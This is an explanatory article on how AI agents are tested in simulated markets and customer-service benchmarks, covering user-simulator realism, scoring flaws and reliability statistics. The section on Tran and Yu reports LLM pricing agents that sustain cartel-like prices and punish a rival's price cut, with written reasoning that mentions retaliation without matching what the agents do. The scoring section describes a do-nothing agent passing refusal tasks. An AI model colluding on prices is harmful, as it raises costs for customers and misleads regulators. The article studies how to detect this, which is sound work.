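How much the incentive check matters depends on the claim. A platform that plans to run this exact seller and prompt can test the rules on it without proving that it maximises profit, because the platform needs to know what the seller does. The other three checks still apply. If the platform wants to predict how independent hotels' agents will behave once their owners have tuned them for profit, a seller that doesn't respond to profit is a poor substitute.

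### Random traders and what the market rules do by themselves

A simulated market can also produce an impressive result when its traders have hardly any intelligence. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that chose prices at random. They measured allocative efficiency, which is the traders' gains as a share of the greatest possible gains.

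The experiment used a continuous double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers until a bid and an offer meet. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that each market had 12 traders and that the programs drew whole-number prices between 1 and 200. When Gode and Sunder barred the programs from bids and offers that would lose money, efficiency was close to 99 per cent, similar to that of markets of business students. Without that restriction, it was at most about 90 per cent.

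*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) shows by example that traders can all avoid losses and still fall short of the largest total gain. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses, but the total gain is only 5. The largest possible gain is 15, which requires the three buyers with the highest values to trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. The auction helps to match them even when prices are random. Buyers with high values can draw higher bids and only the highest bid stands, so the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first.

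Economists have disputed how much of the credit belongs to the market rules. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint imposed by the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that a market's organisers don't know what a good is worth to each buyer and have no reason to stop buyers from bringing more money than that. They argue that refusing to trade at a loss is rational behaviour that Gode and Sunder built into the traders. Tubaro also argues that the programs have more than zero intelligence.

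The critics also dispute the claim that random traders reach the equilibrium price. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the programs' average price can differ from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are not symmetrical. A replication in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* found that the original results depend on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, takes the more qualified position that some market outcomes depend on the traders' intelligence and others do not.

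Random traders remain a useful control despite these replies. If random traders that only avoid losses reach 99 per cent efficiency, a language model that reaches 95 per cent in the same market has not demonstrated skill. A narrow spread of prices would be better evidence of skill, since the random traders failed to produce one. In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft compared its agents with rules for choosing restaurants, which serve a similar purpose. Because random traders' results change with supply, demand and the trading rules, an experimenter should run the traders in the same market as the models.

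Language models can do worse than that benchmark. In the double auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, traders were told to maximise profit. Average efficiency ranged across rounds from 36 to 67 per cent with GPT-5.4, from 58 to 83 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 79 to 91 per cent with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. These markets had more traders than Gode and Sunder's and a limit of 300 turns per round, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The GPT-5.4 traders often improved their offers by one cent at a time until the round ended. They may have earned little because they pursued profit too single-mindedly, so low efficiency doesn't show that a model ignored its incentive.

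The trading rules also affect how models compare. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) placed four buyers and four sellers with fixed values and costs in five kinds of market, and ran each market with four language models. The table gives the average share of the possible gains for all four models and for two of them.

| Trading rules | All four models (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
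|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids and offers, matched centrally | 88.6 | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 35.2 | 81.4 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 68.2 | 54.8 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 59.8 | 51.1 |
| Random pairs bargain once | 56.4 | 81.0 | 33.2 |

Gemini performed best of the four models under central matching and worst in the double auction. Someone who ran only one of these markets could have mistaken an effect of its rules for a trait of the model.

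Even the best possible score depends on how the market matches traders. In Chupilkin's market, the buyers' values are 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. If all the traders stated their true values and costs, central matching would achieve the maximum gain of 120. Random pairing would often match the wrong traders, reducing the average gain to 101.25, or 84 per cent of the maximum. Gemini's 81 per cent in paired bargaining is therefore close to the most that the rules allow, while the same score with central matching would mean that the traders had lost almost a fifth of the available gain.

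### Looking for a reaction that prices don't reveal

Some behaviour does not show up in ordinary results. When simulated sellers keep prices high, researchers often suspect collusion, in which firms share the profits a monopoly would earn. Economists define collusion by whether firms punish a rival that undercuts them, because the rival would otherwise gain customers. If no seller ever undercuts, the experimenter cannot see whether punishment would follow.

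Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test this by copying a simulated market partway through a run. In one copy they force a firm to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, and they leave the other copy alone. Both copies use the same random draws as far as possible, so the difference between them shows how the rival reacts. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is made to charge 1.63, a rival that enforces high prices will cut its own price in the next period.

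One version of a small language model was trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. When each version then played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so they looked equally collusive on those measures. But when one model in a pair was forced to cut its price, the cut was profitable under the first training method, because the rival ignored it, and lost money under the second, because the rival matched it in full. Only four of nine training runs produced this kind of enforcement.

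Tran and Yu used controls to help interpret these reactions. They instructed one model to punish price cuts and confirmed that their test detected the punishment. They also tested agents whose goal covered only the current period, which gave them no reason to punish anyone. One of these agents, gpt-oss-20b, still tended to charge more after its rival had charged more, which an earlier study had treated as evidence of punishment.

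The models' written reasoning was no better as evidence. Pricing agents built on open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 per cent and did match price cuts, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. A regulator who looked only at prices would have missed GPT-5.2's retaliation in most sessions, and one who relied on the written reasoning would have suspected several agents that never retaliated. The forced price cut works as a test only if the experimenter can copy the market. Testing a deployed agent this way would therefore require a replica of its market, or a comparison between similar real markets, which would give less precise results.

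## Comparing simulated customers with real people

A simulated customer needs as much checking as a simulated seller. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used tests in which a model plays the customer. It has 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

In the shop tasks, the agent has tools for looking up orders, cancelling them and arranging returns or exchanges. It also has a written policy that, for example, allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. GPT-4 played the customer in the original version. The simulated customer could see its own instructions and the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and the agent could see the policy but not the customer's instructions.

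One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. When the conversation ends, software compares the shop's database with the single correct result. The agent passes if it arranged the bottle's return, changed nothing else, and mentioned both $54.04 and $41.64.

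This check is fast and needs no human judge, but it works only if every task has one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the simulated customers' instructions until they found no ambiguity. This makes the scoring fairer but the customers less realistic, since real people often contact a shop before they have decided what they want.

Yao and colleagues also noticed that the simulated customer made mistakes. In one conversation, it accepted a replacement lamp without checking its features. They argued that real customers vary in skill too, and that a good agent should cope with all of them. But this argument supports the simulation only if simulated customers make roughly the same mistakes as real ones, and about as often.

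### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

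The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8 per cent with one of them. A shop that relied on that simulator would expect the agent to fail in about 22 of every 100 conversations, but with people it failed in about 36.

Zhou and colleagues compared the customers' behaviour along four dimensions:

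| Dimension | What it covers | A simulator's figure | People's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | GPT-4o: 49.0% of messages polite | 15.3% |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | GPT-5-mini: 43% of words in the first two messages | 32% |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions and challenges | GPT-4o: doubt in 14.6% of messages | 7.3% |
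| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | GPT-4o: change of plan in 19.1% of messages | 8.4% |

Most of these figures are approximate because they come from counting words and phrases. For example, the software counts every "instead" as a change of plan, even if the agent has made no error.

### The User-Sim Index

To turn each count into a score, Zhou and colleagues used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

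Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the model's figure and H is the people's. Identical figures score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. Because the coefficient depends on the ratio of the two figures, a small gap in a rare behaviour can lower the score a lot. If people ask for clarification in 0.8 per cent of their messages and a simulator never asks, the simulator scores zero. The score for a dimension is the average over its counts.

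The index also includes a calibration error, which compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With people, the agent completes 80 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones, but with a simulator it completes 60 per cent of each. Both averages are 60 per cent, but the calibration error is 0.20.

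The last component, R, measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent agree with people's. It is 100 × (1 − the average gap), after rescaling all ratings to run from 0 to 1. The User-Sim Index is the average of the six parts:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + R] / 6

The next table gives the results for six of the simulators and, as a benchmark, a comparison between the groups of people. D1 to D4 are the scores for the four dimensions, in the order of the table above.

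| Customer | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | R | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
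| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, 16.7 points below the human benchmark. Communication style accounts for about 7 points of that gap and calibration error for less than 1. So the index depends heavily on how a simulator writes, which may not matter to a developer who only wants an accurate success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been a better choice than DeepSeek for that developer. It had one of the lowest indices, but its calibration error was the lowest of any simulator and as low as the error between groups of people. However, it may have matched people's success rates for the wrong reasons and might not match them with a different agent.

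Stronger models were not reliably better simulators. OpenAI's scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or write like people, including HumanLM-opinion, scored between 46.9 and 67.2. None of the 31 models tested belongs to the latest generation, but these results give little reason to assume a newer model would do better.

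Better instructions may not make simulated customers more realistic either. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, as people do. But it also expressed doubt in 13 per cent of its messages, about twice as often as people, and showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. One prompt on one model can't show that prompting never works, but the result is a good reason to compare a prompted model with people before using it.

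The models' ratings were also too high. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness an average of 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings overall and for whether it would use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task. A company that used such ratings to measure customer satisfaction would overestimate it.

### How a cooperative customer helps the agent

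In one of the shop tasks, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human customer typed only a name and a postcode, and later wasn't sure which order it was. The human sent eight messages in total. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same request in full sentences and explained that it didn't have the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message, and finished after three messages.

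Each detail that a customer leaves out gives the agent another chance to fail. Suppose an agent carries out 95 per cent of requests correctly once it has all the details, and gets each missing detail 90 per cent of the time. It completes 95 per cent of tasks for a customer who volunteers everything, but 69 per cent (0.95 × 0.9³) for one who leaves out three details.

When a simulated customer rarely objects, a test also shows little about how an agent handles complaints. In one airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The human customer kept saying it was wrong, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for its own confusion and suggested another way to proceed.

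These human customers, however, were crowd workers paid to play a role, with no air purifier to return. A crowd worker may type as little as possible to finish sooner, while somebody waiting for a real refund might look up the order number. Some of the difference in success rates may therefore come from low effort. The study may also understate how often people object, because real customers have more reason to get angry.

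The researchers used GPT-5 to decide which human conversations to keep, which adds some uncertainty. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. If it tended to reject curt or careless customers, the remaining people were more like the simulators than a random sample would have been, and the true gap is larger.

### Differences between groups of people

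A simulator that accurately represents the average customer could still be wrong about many individual customers. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

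The agent's average success rate was therefore 50 per cent with the simulator, compared with 45.2 per cent with the American participants. The gap was larger for some groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks it had completed with the simulator three times out of five.

Part of the first gap comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the hardest group probably included tasks that were difficult but not impossible. Selection is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60 to 39 per cent, but that figure is based on only three tasks.

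The American participants were either white people who mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The table compares calibration error, in percentage points, for participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
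| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0 | 18.9 |

The difference between the American groups was statistically significant when the researchers combined all ages and adjusted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the differences between countries were not. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded at 52.1 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second group had only 22 people. The study can't separate dialect from race, because they always went together in the sample.

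A company that tested its agent with one simulator would get one success rate and would not see this difference. Giving the simulator an identity did not reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it a typical name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but doing the same with Nairobi raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

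### Predicting what a shopper does next

People shopping for themselves are a stricter comparison than people playing a role. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 230,965 actions from 31,865 real shopping sessions on Amazon. At each step, a model had to predict the shopper's next action from the page and the shopper's earlier actions.

A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the kind of action, the exact button or product, and any text the shopper typed. DeepSeek-R1 did best among the models given only instructions, with 11.86 per cent correct. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 17.26 per cent after training on other sessions from the same data. These low scores partly reflect the strict rule, since a person would also struggle to guess a stranger's next click. The models also saw only each page's text and structure, without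 the product pictures that influence real shoppers.

The kinds of mistakes are more informative. Lu and colleagues found that people searched an average of 2.82 times per session, often rewording a search or correcting a typo. One shopper typed "tee conector" and then searched again with the right spelling, whereas Claude clicked on a product from the first search. The untrained models also used filters and bought products too often. The researchers suspect this is because developers train and test models on completing tasks, while most real shoppers leave without buying anything.

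Only 14 per cent of the sessions ended in a purchase. F1, the measure used to score predictions of the final step, combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of real purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20 per cent and the best trained model scored 34 per cent. If the test sessions had the same share of purchases as the whole dataset, predicting a purchase every time would have scored about 24 per cent, which is better than the untrained models did.

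*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported a much better result for purchases. Forty people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and a model given each person's background and habits then repeated the tasks. The model matched people's decisions to buy or not with an F1 of 0.9, but agreement was much easier than in ordinary browsing because the instructions told participants to find a product and add it to their basket. The model and the person it simulated chose the same product only about 2 per cent of the time. The model also gave lower satisfaction ratings than people did, whereas GPT-5.1 gave generous ratings in the study by Zhou and colleagues, so no single correction would fix the ratings of every simulator.

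Lu and colleagues conclude that models may already be useful for finding usability problems or simulating traffic on a site, but not for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page and often depend on detecting small differences. Errors in simulating individual shoppers can cancel out in totals, so these results don't show whether simulated demand responds correctly to prices.

### Visa's 57 per cent

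Visa (2026) tested 22 models in 15 shopping scenarios, three times each, for 990 runs in total. The products were televisions, laptops and a hair appliance, and according to Roberts the shopper was another AI agent, which disclosed only some of its needs. In one scenario, the shopper wants a television and says a relative recommended a brand. The tested agent has to ask questions to find out the budget and requirements such as support for a particular video format.

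The models passed 57.2 per cent of the runs. A Google model and a Meta model shared the top score of 82.2 per cent, and the worst model scored 28.9 per cent. A week later, 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, reported an overall rate of 56.6 per cent, or about six fewer passes.

To pass, an agent had to uncover every requirement on the shopper's list and then make the right decision, which could be to buy nothing. An agent that bought a suitable television without asking about the video format would fail, because Visa wanted to rule out lucky guesses. The failure rate of 42.8 per cent therefore overstates the rate of bad purchases. Visa reports that 54 per cent of the failed runs ended in a purchase, which is about 23 per cent of all runs, and some of those purchases may have suited the shopper. In about 20 per cent of all runs, the agent failed without buying anything.

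Visa's simulated shopper holds back information, so it avoids one of the main faults that Zhou and colleagues found in simulators. It still differs from a person, who may not know whether the video format matters, may change the budget after seeing the prices, or may give up after the sixth question. Real shoppers could therefore make the task harder, or they could make it easier if they would accept a television that lacks one item on the list. Visa's announcement gives no results with human shoppers, so the 57 per cent score measures how well agents extract a fixed list of needs from another agent and act on it. The score also leaves out checkout and payment, which Visa plans to add.

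Visa has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of products meant to make purchases by agents more trustworthy, and evidence that agents make mistakes helps to sell them. It also promotes a survey in which 23 per cent of US consumers trusted AI to handle their payments, rising to 61 per cent if Visa secured the transaction. But Visa also benefits if people let agents shop for them, and it describes the benchmark as complementary research rather than directly part of its product range. Outsiders can check some of its work using the published pass rule and replays of the agents' attempts, but an independent group should repeat the test with people before anyone treats the number as a failure rate for real shopping.

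### Ranking agents and finding faults

Simulators may still be useful despite these errors. If a simulator raises every agent's score by about the same amount, it will still rank them correctly. It can also find faults at a scale that would be too expensive with people. Zhou and colleagues themselves recommend simulators for broad comparisons between agents, followed by a smaller test with people.

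The human comparisons don't show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each used only one agent. When Zhou and colleagues ran five of their simulators with a second agent, the simulators' order by User-Sim Index stayed almost the same, which helps a developer choose a simulator but not an agent.

The ranking may be wrong if simulated customers volunteer everything, because an agent then gains nothing from asking good questions. In the Visa study, the five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2 per cent of their runs, compared with 44.4 per cent for the five that uncovered the fewest. Suppose a rival to the agent in the earlier calculation carries out only 90 per cent of complete requests correctly but gets each missing detail 98 per cent of the time. The rival succeeds less often with a customer who volunteers everything (90 per cent against 95) but more often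 with one who leaves out three details (85 per cent against 69).

Comparisons also need the same simulator throughout. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, GPT-4o's success rate as an agent ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. A developer who switched simulators between two releases could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent. Large gaps are more reliable than small ones. An agent that passes 82 per cent of Visa's runs is very probably better at this kind of shopping than one that passes 29 per cent. But the third-placed agent passed 76 per cent, only three runs out of 45 behind the leaders, and that order could easily change with human shoppers or even if the same test were repeated.

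There is a stronger case for using simulated customers to find an agent's faults. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures and 24.5 per cent of the human ones. A developer who reads simulated failures will find plenty of agent errors, and an error such as refunding the wrong order is a fault whether the customer is simulated or real.

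The mix of faults in the simulated conversations would mislead that developer, though. Agents left out or misstated required information in 31.4 per cent of them, but in only 12.2 to 23.6 per cent of conversations with the various groups of people. Agents also took unnecessary actions, such as changing something the customer hadn't asked about, less often with the simulator than with any group. The researchers attributed 62.2 per cent of the failures with people to the customer, often because of a misunderstanding or an incomplete answer. A better agent might have prevented some of these by checking what the customer meant, but a simulator that follows its instructions closely produces fewer such failures to learn from.

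Checking a close ranking with real people takes a fairly large sample. A company would need about 350 independent conversations per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. That is fewer than the 495 that Zhou and colleagues collected for their one agent, so a company could realistically use tests with real people to choose between two finalists.

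## Scoring, repeating and setting a pass mark

Even a test with hundreds of real people can give an agent the wrong score if the software that marks each attempt is faulty. τ-bench, for example, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. On these tasks, the software passes the agent if the database is unchanged at the end. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, pointed out that an agent that returns only empty replies would therefore pass 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

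Customers ask for impossible things, so a good test should include some impossible requests. But a combined score can hide how little an agent gets done. An agent can pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks by doing nothing. One that passes 30 tasks (60 per cent) may have passed all 19 of these and only 11 of the other 31 (35 per cent). A tester can avoid this by scoring the two groups separately and running a do-nothing agent for comparison. Requiring the agent to give the customer the right reason for refusing would also help.

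Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used agent benchmarks. In seven, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven also had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability, or could not pass even with it. Some faults lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, so a leading open-source agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

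Answer keys can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others cost. The others cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The agent failed the task because the key gave $1,628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that agents that copied an email's text exactly as shown failed all ten tasks of that kind, because the instructions and the key represented line breaks differently. A shopping benchmark would have a similar error if two kettles met the request and its key listed only one.

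In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a web page about the remaining 26, lists the kinds of error, which include wrong passenger details, ambiguous requests, and answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights when the airline's policy forbids it. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, the 2026 version, τ³-bench, has more than 75 task fixes, and the original now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. An agent that does nothing can still pass an impossible task after the answer key is corrected, so the do-nothing comparison is still worth running.

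### When a model does the marking

Some tasks have no simple answer key, so developers use a language model to judge the result. In WebArena, a test of website use, the model judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was that no answer existed. Judges can also be too strict. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers checked 58 verdicts by an automated grader of programming tasks. They considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed an agent that should have passed.

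These errors can raise a weak agent's score and lower a strong one's, making the two look more alike. Suppose a judge fails 5 per cent of correct purchases and passes 20 per cent of wrong ones. An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time will score 65 per cent (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2), while one that is right 95 per cent of the time will score 91 per cent.

A tester has to check some passes and some failures by hand to estimate how often each is wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. It could therefore find unfair failures but not undeserved passes, which are the more dangerous mistake for someone about to give an agent a credit card.

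### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, its pass^k on that task is pᵏ. Developers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k is less suitable for shopping than for programming, because wrong deliveries are harder to discard than bad drafts of code.

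The table compares the two kinds of agent described earlier, which both average 80 per cent.

| Agent | pass^1 (%) | pass^5 (%) | pass^10 (%) | pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Succeeds on every task with probability 0.8 | 80 | 33 | 11 | 99.97 |

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites early results for GPT-4o on τ-bench's shop tasks, where the model succeeded in 61 per cent of single runs and had a pass^8 of 25 per cent. With a 61 per cent chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent, so it was fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

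Testers need some care when estimating pass^k from a few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33 per cent, but the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five runs that contain only successes:

C(8,5) / C(10,5) = 56 / 252 ≈ 22 per cent

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the simpler method in effect counts the same successful run more than once. If the agent's true chance of success is 0.8, its true pass^5 is 33 per cent, but the simpler method gives an average of 41 per cent over many ten-run tests.

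Pass^k is still an average, so it can hide changes in individual tasks, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 98 shop tasks before and after further training. Its average success rate rose from 64.0 to 67.9 per cent. It did better on 45 tasks and worse on 16, although only ten of these changes were statistically significant. A company whose customers often request one of those 16 tasks might have been better off with the old model.

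### How much a small test can show

Suppose an agent succeeds on 12 of 15 different tasks. Its score is 80 per cent, but its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be much lower or higher. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 12 successes in 15, this gives about 55 to 93 per cent. For 80 in 100, it gives 71 to 87.

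The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with so few tasks. For 12 successes in 15, it gives an upper limit just above 100 per cent. For 15 in 15, it gives a range of 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval is 80 to 100 per cent.

Running the same 15 tasks three times each still tests the agent on only 15 tasks. If it succeeds on the same 12 every time, the second and third runs add no information about how it would do on a new task. Entering 36 successes out of 45 into the formula would then give a range of 66 to 89 per cent, which is much too narrow.

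Milletarì and Kundu show how to account for both kinds of variation. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/N) / M

B is the variance between tasks in the agent's true success rate, p. W is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces the error from both B and W, but adding runs reduces only the error from W. For the agent that always succeeds on the same 80 per cent of tasks, B is 0.16 and W is 0, so 15 tasks give a standard error of 10.3 percentage points however many times each is run. For the agent with a 0.8 chance of success on every task, B is 0 and W is 0.16, so running each of the 15 tasks three times reduces the standard error to 6.0 points, the same as running 45 tasks once.

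In their example, with 20 simulated tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, while treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5. The remedy is to average the runs within each task and then calculate the uncertainty across tasks, much as Zhu and Chang did with the guests in their hotel audit. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents that analyse biology data, follows this procedure.

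Repeated runs are more useful to somebody who cares only about the tasks in the test. If a household orders the same 15 groceries every week, enough runs of those 15 orders will show precisely how well the agent handles them. The wider interval is for predicting how the agent would do with other orders, and it depends on the tested tasks being similar to those orders.

### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

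Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that consistency is only one part of reliability. They borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics in four groups:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs end the same way, with similar steps and costs? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
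| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change? | Success after tool failures, changes of data format and rewording, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, Brier score (a combined measure) |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks with no violation, severity of violations |

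The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The outcome metric is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. It equals 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the earlier comparison, the agent that always succeeds on the same tasks would score 1 and the other would score 0.36. With only five runs per task, the second agent would average about 0.49, because results from so few runs often look more consistent than the agent is. An earlier version of the metric gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after readers spotted the mistake.

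They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that often require web browsing. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the requests, changed data formats and made a fifth of tool calls fail. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents handled tool failures well but were often sensitive to rewording. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a financial error, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare.

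How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives one agent an accuracy of 27.6 per cent and a reliability of 0.76, while the most accurate agent has 80.0 per cent and 0.85. Accuracy nearly triples while reliability rises by only 0.09, but reliability had much less room to rise, partly because most agents already score above 0.9 for robustness. An agent can also score well on consistency by failing predictably. The least accurate agent, at 16.7 per cent, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most of the others.

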